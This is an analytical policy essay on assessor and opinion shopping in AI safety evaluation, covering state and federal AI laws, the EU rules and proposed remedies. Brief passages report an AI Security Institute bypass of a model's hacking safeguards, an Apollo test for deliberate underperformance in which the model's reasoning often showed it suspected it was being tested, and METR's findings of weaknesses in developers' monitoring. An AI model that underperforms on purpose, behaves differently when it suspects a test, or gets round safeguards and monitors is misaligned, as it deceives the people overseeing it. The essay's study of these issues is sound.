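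METR published two more reports on Anthropic in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of a catastrophe had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), the accompanying assessment found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, which was awkward for the company because its chief executive had just called for a slower pace.

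OpenAI has also published unwelcome findings. Its guide for evaluators describes how the UK's AI Security Institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. The guide also covers an Apollo Research test of whether the same model would deliberately do badly if a high score might stop its release. The model answered correctly, but Apollo read its reasoning and found signs in 52% of the samples that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control samples. If OpenAI had wanted only a favourable verdict, it could have refused Apollo access to the reasoning.

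Developers have also kept working with METR after it criticised them. METR's list of publications shows that it found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring in March, gave its critical review in May, and still tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. OpenAI let a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in its monitoring. The two employees published their findings in October, two months after the Hugging Face report. If either developer punished criticism, it would probably have stopped inviting METR by then.

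These examples come from only two developers, and mostly from one assessor that has its own funding and a reputation to protect. They are weak evidence about developers that publish few outside assessments, or about commercial assessors that depend on fees. They also include only published assessments. But they make it hard to argue that Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose METR because it is lenient.

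### Why nobody can run the auditors' test yet

In auditing, researchers can estimate what opinion a company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about switching auditors. Nobody can do this for AI developers yet.

The first obstacle is that there are too few cases. Lennox had data on 828 dismissals of American auditors. If ten AI developers each changed assessors once a year, they would take more than 80 years to reach that number. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but these include no changes because the assessor was the same each time.

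The verdicts would also have to be comparable. An auditor either gives a going-concern opinion or doesn't, and every company's accounts follow much the same format. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly check, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In its October review, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the reasoning behind it, so a researcher would have to decide whether to count that review as favourable.

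The researcher would then need to predict the verdict from facts about the developer, as Lennox did using companies' finances. Most of the relevant facts are confidential, and so are most changes of assessor.

Researchers can check financial audit opinions against later bankruptcies, but they have no similar way to check a verdict that the risk of a catastrophe is low.

A more modest test may be possible sooner. Griffin and colleagues learned a lot about rating agencies by comparing two agencies' assumptions about the same product. Researchers could make a similar comparison if two assessors examined the same AI model and published their results. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo both tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, but the Institute studied its safeguards against hacking and Apollo studied its honesty under testing, so their results can't show which assessor is stricter.

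## Could an AI developer shop for legal assurances?

A developer may also want an outside judgment of its legal position. A law firm could write an opinion that a planned release complies with a statute or with the developer's own published safety framework, or an approved assessor could issue a certificate for the developer to use as evidence if someone sues it. People bought tax-shelter opinions largely for protection against penalties, so how tempted a developer is to shop for legal assurances depends on what those assurances would protect it from.

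Safety frameworks used to be voluntary, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Whether a release complies with a developer's own framework is therefore now a legal question. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks.

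### What a law firm would have to decide

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by leaving out safeguards that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that OpenAI needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

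A law firm advising on that release would have had to decide whether the framework required the safeguards for every high-risk model or only for those that were also highly autonomous. It would also have needed to know how autonomous this model was. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy, and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The firm could have stated that it assumed OpenAI's answer was correct, then given an opinion only on the framework's wording. Such an opinion might be honest and well argued, but its conclusion would depend on the fact that was most in doubt. KPMG's letters on BLIPS also relied on convenient factual assumptions, though KPMG had good reason to think they were false.

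This example is hypothetical. The statement Nolan quotes cites OpenAI's testing and its internal safety group but does not mention an outside law firm. OpenAI may well have taken legal advice, as large companies usually do, but that would not show that it had shopped for a favourable opinion.

Two later disputes raise similar questions. In September the Midas Project said that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

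### Why a legal opinion is easier to shop for than a test

In American law, attorney–client privilege generally keeps confidential what a client and a lawyer say to each other when the client is seeking legal advice. A developer could ask three firms about a planned release, hear from two that it would break the law, and keep only the third firm's letter. The public would normally never learn about the other two opinions.

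A developer has less freedom to hide test results than legal advice. When a large developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments under its framework, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The act doesn't require similar disclosure of legal advice. Privilege also covers only communications with the lawyer, not the underlying facts, so a developer can't make a bad test result confidential just by sending it to a law firm.

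Legal privilege is useful because a developer might avoid asking whether a doubtful release was lawful if every unfavourable opinion became public. Publishing all legal advice would therefore be a riskier remedy for opinion shopping than publishing all test results.

Competent lawyers can also disagree about the law because it is so new. SB 53 refers to "materially" misleading statements and "substantially modified" models, and courts have had little time to interpret these terms. Each developer writes its own framework, so a ruling on one company's wording may not settle what another's means. In the theory of credit ratings, issuers gain more from shopping when honest agencies disagree more, and the same should be true of clients choosing among lawyers.

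Changing the framework is often easier for a developer than seeking an accommodating legal opinion. SB 53 allows the change if the developer publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. An accommodating opinion is most useful to a developer that has already released the model or doesn't want to draw attention to a weaker rule.

### How far does the comparison with tax opinions go?

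| | Tax-shelter opinion | Opinion on compliance with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Would a court probably uphold the tax position? | Does the release comply with the act and the developer's framework? |
| Source of the facts | The seller and the client | The developer |
| Main legal benefit | Could block a penalty of 20% or 40% of the unpaid tax | Could help show that a public statement was made in good faith |
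| Who bears the cost of a wrong opinion | Mainly the Treasury | Possibly anyone the model harms |
| Number of buyers | Hundreds for one product | A handful of developers, with different models |

In the earlier example of a $20 million gain, the tax letter saved the buyer $1.6 million if the shelter failed, and Brown & Wood charged as little as $50,000 for such a letter. The fines under SB 53 give developers a weaker reason to buy a letter. The duty to follow a framework applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Fines for several violations could add up, but a developer has much more to fear from private lawsuits after a serious accident.

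The small number of developers also makes it harder to sell legal opinions as a standard product, as Brown & Wood did. A firm advising on an AI release would have to address a particular model and framework, so it would gain less from a template.

### When is a lawyer's advice a defence?

In the United States, relying on a lawyer's advice is usually evidence about what the client believed, not a complete defence. It helps most when the law punishes only people who acted knowingly or in bad faith. Courts generally ask whether the client gave the lawyer all the important facts, sought the advice before acting and honestly followed it. If the law punishes a violation regardless of what the person believed, the advice normally does not excuse it.

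SB 53 treats statements and conduct differently. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, but exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Careful legal advice could help a developer meet both conditions. A legal opinion based on facts the developer knew were wrong should not help, because the developer would not have made the statement in good faith.

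The penalty for breaking the framework has no such exemption, and the act does not require the attorney general to prove that the developer knew it was breaking the rules. Legal advice therefore probably wouldn't be a defence, though a court might set a smaller penalty because of it. A developer with a sincere but mistaken legal opinion could avoid punishment for its claim of compliance but still owe a penalty for breaking the framework.

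In a private lawsuit for negligence, the question would be whether the developer took reasonable care. A law firm's opinion that the release was legal is little evidence of whether it was safe. The opinion might help the developer more against punitive damages, which are extra damages for especially blameworthy conduct.

A developer that uses legal advice to defend itself may have to disclose its other communications with lawyers on the same subject, because courts generally do not let a client reveal the helpful advice and hide the rest. For a developer that consulted three firms, this could include the two refusals. If OpenAI defended its safety claims in the California case by pointing to legal advice, it would probably have to let the state examine that advice.

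### The liability shield that California dropped

A certificate can give a developer more protection than a lawyer's letter if the legislature gives it legal force. California considered this in SB 813. The first version would have let private bodies designated by the attorney general certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a defence to a lawsuit unless the misconduct was intentional.

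In *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity". It would have covered both the developer of a certified product and businesses that used it, even if they had been careless. The committee thought such businesses might avoid looking for dangers, because knowing about a danger could make their misconduct look intentional. It also expected catering, with certifiers lowering their standards to compete for clients. The attorney general would have assessed each certifier's plan but could not have changed it.

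Fathom, a non-profit that hoped to become a certifier itself, sponsored the bill. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom argues that companies would volunteer for checks in return for a trusted signal and "legal clarity". The argument is somewhat persuasive where participation is voluntary, because a developer that gains nothing from certification may never agree to be assessed. Fathom says participation should not be optional for catastrophic risks.

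But legal protection also makes a lenient certifier more valuable. Suppose a developer estimates it has a 5% chance of losing a $400 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $20 million. Complete immunity would be worth up to that much. A certificate that only reduced the chance of losing to 4% would still be worth $4 million, several times the estimated price of a basic audit. The developer could afford to try several certifiers, and the people it might injure would have no say in which one it chose.

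In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to weaken the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with contrary evidence. Plaintiffs usually have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption might have given developers little extra protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) shows that the bill had no liability shield by June 2026.

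The governor signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a state agency will designate as qualified to assess AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria. A developer can choose its IVO and pay it at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

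The law still gives audits a small role in lawsuits. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit "has been performed" to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Read literally, this applies whatever the audit found. A developer might therefore cite an audit that went badly, though the injured person's lawyers would presumably ask to see the findings.

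### What would a Connecticut certificate prove?

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) creates a pilot scheme in which the state's consumer-protection department can approve up to five independent verification organizations to verify AI models. The pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030.

The act does not say who assigns an IVO to a developer or who pays for the work. It refers to "persons seeking verification" from an IVO, which suggests that developers will choose their own. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also predicts that developers will select and pay their certifiers under such schemes.

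Each organisation that applies to become an IVO must propose its own definition of "acceptable levels of risk" and ways to measure whether models meet it. The department then agrees minimum standards with each IVO it approves. These standards could rule out the worst certifiers, but one approved IVO may still accept more risk than another. A developer that can compare their definitions could go first to the IVO that accepts the most risk, and would then have no refusal from another IVO to disclose.

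A certificate would be admissible evidence in a private lawsuit over injury or property damage, but only if the harm fell within the scope that the state had approved for the IVO. It would not give the developer immunity, and the act does not require the court to presume that a certified developer was careful. An injured person could still argue that the IVO was wrong or too lenient.

The limit on scope should discourage developers from shopping for an IVO with narrow checks. A certificate that covered only privacy problems, for example, would not help a developer whose model caused a physical injury.

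The act also keeps the certificate out of enforcement cases brought by the attorney general or state agencies, so developers can't use it to avoid government penalties the way tax-shelter buyers used their letters. In private lawsuits, the certificate loses its value if the developer acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. The condition about misleading the IVO addresses the problem of doubtful facts in the KPMG letters.

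An IVO can lose its approval if a model it verified causes harm that exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. This gives the IVO a reason to be careful, but mainly about risks likely to show up before the pilot ends.

The act does not expressly require a developer to tell a second IVO, or the public, that a first one refused to verify its model. The department could probably fill this gap, because it decides what IVOs must report each year and must require developers to take part "in a manner that is transparent to the public". It must also evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, but the suggested criteria, which include industry participation and the effectiveness of the standards, do not cover how developers choose between IVOs. If the department recorded every application and refusal, researchers would have some of the data they now lack on how AI developers choose assessors.

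### Would lawyers' duties and courts prevent it?

Lawyers have professional duties that most AI evaluators do not. They must give candid, independent advice and must not knowingly help a client commit fraud. A lawyer who breaks these rules can lose the right to practise, and several lawyers went to prison over tax shelters.

These duties restrain lawyers from knowingly writing false opinions, but they do little to stop a client from picking the most favourable of several honest ones.

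The threat of a lawsuit is a similarly incomplete check on law firms. It is mainly the client who can sue over careless advice, and a client that wanted a favourable letter may not complain until the letter fails to protect it. Outsiders can sometimes sue if the firm knew they would rely on its opinion, so a firm should be more careful with a letter meant for publication than with one meant only for the developer.

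Courts can also reject weak opinions, but they treated Long-Term Capital Management and the BLIPS buyers differently, so a developer could not predict how a judge would treat its letter. The risk of having to disclose other firms' advice is probably a better deterrent, because it makes a letter less useful to a developer that has shopped for it.

That deterrent works only if the developer uses the letter in a dispute. Managers could instead show it to directors who are uneasy about a release, without mentioning that two other firms had refused to write one. SB 53 partly guards against this by protecting employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. Those employees may also know whether the facts in the letter are true.

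## Do the audit rules adopted so far prevent shopping?

None of the rules adopted so far stops an AI developer from choosing its own assessor or requires the developer to explain why it replaced one. The rules differ mainly in which assessors they allow and who sees the report.

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Cooley notes that similar laws in California and New York require no audit. California's SB 813 and Connecticut's pilot scheme offer only voluntary verification.

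The federal government has relied on a promise from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether they work, and have an independent board committee oversee everything.

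The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary but tied to a binding law, the AI Act. Meta declined to sign it that summer. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the closest comparison already in operation, though it does not regulate AI models as such. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an outside audit every year.

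| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord | EU code of practice | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects and pays the assessor? | The developer selects and may pay | The developer hires | The developer selects | The platform selects and pays |
| Is independence defined? | Partly | No | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in detail |
| Must changes of assessor be disclosed? | No, but yearly reports should reveal them | No | No | No, but yearly reports reveal them |
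| Who must get the full report? | Only the developer | The board committee | The EU's AI Office, if confidentiality terms allow | The European Commission and a national regulator |
| Does anyone inspect the assessors? | No | No | No, but the AI Office can test models itself | No, but the Commission can question auditors |

### Who counts as independent?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to be audited from January 2028. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, or make payment depend on the result. The auditor must also have shown competence, including by having worked with people who know the safety of frontier models.

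These conditions rule out the most obvious conflicts, such as an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but the act does not define "financial interest". Accenture, for instance, evaluates Anthropic's models and also earns money by helping businesses adopt them. It could probably audit Anthropic if the term covers only ownership and debts, but probably not if the term covers income that depends on Anthropic's success. The audit report must describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, so the public might at least learn about such a relationship.

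Under the DSA, an auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The Illinois act has no such limits, so a consulting firm could perhaps help a developer write its safety framework and then audit the developer's compliance with it a few months later.

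The EU code takes a broader approach, treating evaluators as independent if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and if the developer does not control their conclusions. A strict reading could exclude a small testing firm that gets most of its income from one developer. It is harder to say whether the code would exclude a group that takes no money from the developer but needs access to its next model.

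The accord does not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also does not say who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One of them might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assurance and would benefit if the rules favoured accredited firms. But the criticism seems correct and is easy to check against what the companies signed.

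Even strict independence rules would do little to stop a developer from shopping among honest assessors, because none of those assessors may have a conflict of interest.

### Trying out an auditor in private

SB 315 addresses selective disclosure. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, whatever the findings. The auditor must say in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the act that covers safety frameworks, describe any material deviations, and recommend improvements.

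The duty to publish covers only the audit that the act requires. Levi and colleagues, who advise companies on the law, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find and fix problems. This is sensible advice, but trial audits would also be an easy way to shop. A developer could commission them from three firms in 2027, publish none of them, and hire the mildest firm for the official audit. The public would see only the official audit, which would look like a pass at the first attempt.

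Cooley advises developers preparing for the audit to review the role of legal privilege. If a developer's lawyers commissioned the trial audits to give legal advice, the developer might also be able to keep some of the results out of later lawsuits.

A developer that expected a bad report could also dismiss its auditor before the report was delivered and hire another. The act specifies when a developer must hire an auditor and how soon it must publish a finished report, but it sets no deadline for finishing the report. The attorney general might call the switch an evasion of the law, but would first have to find out about it, and the developer has no duty to report the dismissal. By contrast, an American public company that dismisses its auditor must announce it within four business days.

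A change of auditor from one year to the next would be easier to see, because each Illinois report must list the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. Outsiders still wouldn't know whether the developer had switched to save money or to avoid another critical report.

SB 315 will give developers a stronger reason to avoid criticism than they had when outside assessment was voluntary. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and a developer that breaks its own safety framework commits a violation. The attorney general receives the redacted audit report, so a deviation found by the auditor may lead to a state case. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators". This makes honest audits more useful to the public, but it also gives developers more reason to choose a lenient auditor.

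The maximum fine for skipping the audit is $1 million for a first offence, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate an audit one level above the most basic would cost. The companies covered by the law could easily afford the fine, so bad publicity would probably deter them more.

### Who decides what the auditor examines?

Illinois developers will have less control over scope than developers have had in voluntary assessments. They must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything they publish under the act. They can make the auditor read documents on their premises and can restrict note-taking, but they can't limit the audit to a few agreed questions, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

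The act also limits the audit to checking whether the developer has a safety framework, follows it, publishes the required reports and makes truthful statements about its risks. The auditor does not have to decide whether the models are safe, so a developer with an undemanding framework can get a good report from a strict auditor. The audit does not cover the separate duty to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, except where that duty overlaps with the framework.

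Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, that phrase refers to a detailed body of rules. AI safety has no equivalent yet, so two competent auditors could disagree about which standards apply and what counts as substantial compliance. This leaves developers more room to shop.

Under the accord, the companies' own timetable gives them a good deal of control. It originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed to several, which Stan sets out:

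- By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

So a company can choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will apply, and before the board committee meets. American public companies, by contrast, must leave the choice to independent directors. Under the accord, the committee receives the auditor's reports, which is useful, but managers may already have picked the auditor by then.

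Four weeks is also a short time to find an auditor. Few organisations can assess advanced models, and a company in a hurry will probably turn to a firm it already knows. That could be an experienced evaluator such as METR, or the accounting or cybersecurity firm that already checks the company's ordinary controls. Either would count, because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator" without setting any competence requirements. The companies have set no date for finishing the audits.

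Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". According to Mascellino, Trump described it as morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. A company that missed the deadline or hired an obviously weak auditor would not face a fine, but it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure.

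### Who sees a bad report?

A regulator that reads the whole report can notice when an auditor has found serious problems and described them gently, but Illinois officials may not see the whole report. The developer must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer can still make the redactions the act allows. The developer must keep the full version for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years after that.

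The state may still obtain an unredacted report in some cases. The Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom-of-information requests, so it evidently expected officials to have one sometimes. For example, a court could order a developer to hand one over during a lawsuit. But the attorney general would first need grounds to sue, and the best grounds might be in the redacted passages.

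A developer can't redact a finding just because it is embarrassing. Redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, and the developer must describe and justify them where it safely can. But a weakness in a company's monitoring is both embarrassing and a security matter, so the developer may still be able to redact it. Anthropic said it redacted details from METR's November assessment because they could help other developers move faster. In Illinois, that reason would probably count as protecting trade secrets.

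The requirements that the auditor checks include the redaction rules, so the 2029 auditor could in principle object to what the developer cut from the 2028 report, but the developer will choose that auditor too.

European regulators are in a better position. Under the DSA, a platform can remove confidential information from the public version of its audit report but must send the complete version to the Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for each removal. Under the AI code, a developer sends a report on each covered model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The developer must attach the available reports from outside evaluators as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

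If a developer hired two evaluators and one was critical, the AI Office should therefore normally receive both reports, even if the public sees neither. A developer could still use a confidentiality clause in the evaluator's contract to keep a report from the Office. But such a clause would look suspicious, and the AI Act gives the Office powers to demand information.

### Who checks the assessors?

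None of the four instruments provides for public inspection of assessors, the safeguard with the strongest evidence behind it in financial auditing. In Illinois, no official approves auditors in advance or repeats part of their work, and the penalties apply to the developer. Auditors there don't need a licence, so an auditor that passed every client could not lose one, though it would risk its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

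Some auditors want tougher rules for their own profession. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Desai also wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. Established firms have an interest in rules that keep out cheaper competitors, but the fear of being undercut fits the evidence from vehicle inspections in Chile.

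Stricter entry rules could also make assurance more expensive, and Desai warns that smaller developers will go without it if the price gets too high. In frontier AI, the rules could shrink a pool of assessors that is already very small.

The EU has a partial substitute for inspection. The AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance or if the Office is investigating a serious risk. This works like a back-check by an assessor the developer did not choose. If the Office found a danger that the developer's own evaluator had missed, both would face questions about why. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers under the act.

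How much this deters shopping will depend on how often the Office uses the power. An evaluation that happens only after a suspected violation would probably worry an assessor much less than the random back-checks in Gujarat did.

The code also lets a developer skip independent evaluation if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example by keeping a public call open for 20 working days, and still cannot appoint one. Some exception is necessary while evaluators are so scarce. But the developer runs the search and decides who is qualified, so it could reject a strict evaluator by citing inexperience or poor security. It would have to justify this to the AI Office, which could ask who had applied. A second exception covers models at least as safe as one already assessed, and the developer also makes the initial judgement about whether a model meets that standard.

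### What have the platform audits shown?

The DSA lets the audited company choose its auditor, but it limits the auditor's other work for the company, makes the report public and gives regulators the full text. If these conditions did nothing to prevent opinion shopping, the audits would probably find almost nothing wrong.

In the first public reports, from late 2024, auditors reached negative conclusions on individual duties at several of the largest platforms, including X, which had hired FTI Consulting. So assessors chosen and paid by a company will sometimes publish adverse findings about it. METR has also published adverse findings about Anthropic, though it was not paid.

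One reason not to read too much into this is that the DSA contains many specific duties, and an auditor can give a platform a negative conclusion for something as small as an item missing from a transparency report. Because such a duty leaves less room for leniency, an auditor may find it much easier to be strict about it than about whether a platform has properly assessed the risks it poses to elections or to children, which is closer to what an AI auditor has to judge.

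The overall grade also obscures differences between platforms. An auditor rates each duty "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. This stops an auditor from using good results on other duties to offset a failure, but it gives a platform that missed one minor duty the same overall grade as one that missed ten important ones. Readers therefore have to compare the conclusions duty by duty.

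A platform that receives anything less than a positive opinion has a month to report how it will respond, and must justify any recommendation it does not follow. It must publish that response along with the audit. A company that disagrees with its auditor can therefore say so publicly without replacing the auditor, and outsiders can judge the argument. The Illinois act requires the auditor to give the reason for any deviation but has no comparable procedure for the company to respond.

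Researchers can learn little from the early rounds about whether platforms drop strict auditors. In the first round, no platform had a previous DSA auditor to drop. The second round allowed only one comparison for each of about two dozen services, several of which belong to the same company. Because every report names the auditor, researchers can check whether each change followed a negative opinion, but they would need many more years of reports to use anything like Lennox's method. Platforms also do not have to explain a change or ask the outgoing auditor to comment.

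Researchers can already test the auditors in another way, by comparing their conclusions with the findings of the Commission's own investigations. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data, and anyone can compare that decision with what X's auditor had concluded about the same duties. As the Commission issues more decisions, such comparisons could show which audit firms tend to miss violations. There is no similar series of official findings on AI developers yet.

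### Would federal licences change this?

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would rely on licensed independent verification organisations to check developers. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also has a subtitle on independent verification. Licensing would go further than SB 315 because the government could refuse unqualified assessors and withdraw licences from careless ones.

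But a developer that could choose its IVO would still have reason to look for the most lenient licensed one. Chile's vehicle inspection stations also needed government permission, and competition still made them more lenient.

SB 315 also lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois audit requirement, if the state's emergency-management agency has designated it as a substitute. The substitute must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so the voluntary accord would not qualify. If a federal IVO scheme qualified, each developer could choose either system and switch later by notifying the agency. It could then compare the auditors available under both systems before choosing.

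## What stronger designs have been proposed, and what are the objections?

Anthropic, several researchers and some think tanks want someone other than the developer to choose the assessor, at least for the most dangerous systems. Other proposals let the developer choose but are meant to make opinion shopping unprofitable or easier to detect.

### Rating assessors and assigning them at random

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed rules for frontier developers, including itself. Each developer would regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. To prevent "evaluator shopping", Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on set criteria, such as the rigour of their published reasoning. The agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, "particularly in high-stakes cases".

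The developer would apparently still choose its evaluator in ordinary cases, and it might use public ratings to find the least demanding one. But Anthropic also suggests, as one option, that an agency could reject an evaluation if the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough, or got too little time or access. The agency could then bar the developer from releasing further models until the problem was fixed, which would make hiring a weak evaluator risky.

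The main difficulty, as with assigning credit-rating agencies, is that nobody may know for years which evaluators were accurate. A government agency might therefore reward those who write persuasively or share its views. Rigour is easier to judge than accuracy, though, because readers can see whether an evaluator explained its evidence and admitted the gaps. An agency could also test evaluators much as the GAO tested ethics boards, by giving them a system with a deliberate fault and seeing who notices.

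### Letting developers pay but not choose

According to MINT Research, Miles Brundage has suggested financing audits through pooled industry funding or under a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". He is more confident that the field should choose an explicit policy than about which one it should choose. He thinks that without one, the field may drift towards developer funding and weak standards.

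Preventing opinion shopping depends more on who chooses the assessor than on who pays. Pooled funding alone would not stop it, because assessors would still need developers to pick them. Under Brundage's other rule, the developer still pays, but somebody else chooses the assessor.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would select and pay the assessors. Leading developers would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which was roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the spending levels of the time. The fund would rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

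Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to start the fund. Developers might then influence the people who choose their assessors, so Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. That helps, but a developer that disliked a report could still stop contributing unless the law required it to pay.

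The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one body to handle accreditation and funding. A single body would be simpler to run, but a developer that gained influence over it could affect both who qualifies and who gets paid.

Any appointing body also needs the power to secure access for its assessors. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them, from a company reviewing itself up to an auditor that someone else appoints and pays. The top grade also requires access rights that the auditor can enforce. Without them, a developer could accept the assigned assessor but show it very little.

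### Making insurers pay for bad judgements

An essay in AI Frontiers, republished by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), argues for mandatory liability insurance instead of verifiers that developers select and pay. A certifier that underestimates a risk may lose some reputation, but an insurer must pay the claims, so it has a reason to hire accurate assessors and charge careless developers more. LawAI adds that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains more from fire safety than any one homeowner does. By the same reasoning, an insurer covering several AI developers would gain from safety research that they could all use.

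Developers could still shop for insurers. Suppose a developer causes an average of $20 million of insured harm a year, and five insurers make honest estimates that follow a bell curve around that figure, with a standard deviation of $5 million. The lowest estimate will be about $14.2 million on average. A developer that buys from the most optimistic insurer gets a cheap policy, much as a bond issuer gets a high rating from the most optimistic agency. But this insurer loses nearly $6 million a year and will probably raise its price or leave the market.

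This correction fails for very large accidents. Suppose an accident causing $100 billion of damage has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected cost is $100 million a year. An insurer with $2 billion of capital can't lose more than its capital, so its expected loss is only $2 million a year, and it could profitably undercut an insurer able to pay the full claim. The developer would then be shopping for an insurer with too little capital to have a financial reason to account for the worst outcomes. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring more capital, though few private insurers could cover a $100 billion loss.

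Trout (2024) proposes compulsory disaster insurance in which developers pay a fee for each large training run. The recommended fee depends on effective compute, which is roughly computing power adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. Developers couldn't lower a fee set by a fixed formula by shopping for a favorable assessor. But if the fee depended only on effective compute, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for the same size of run.

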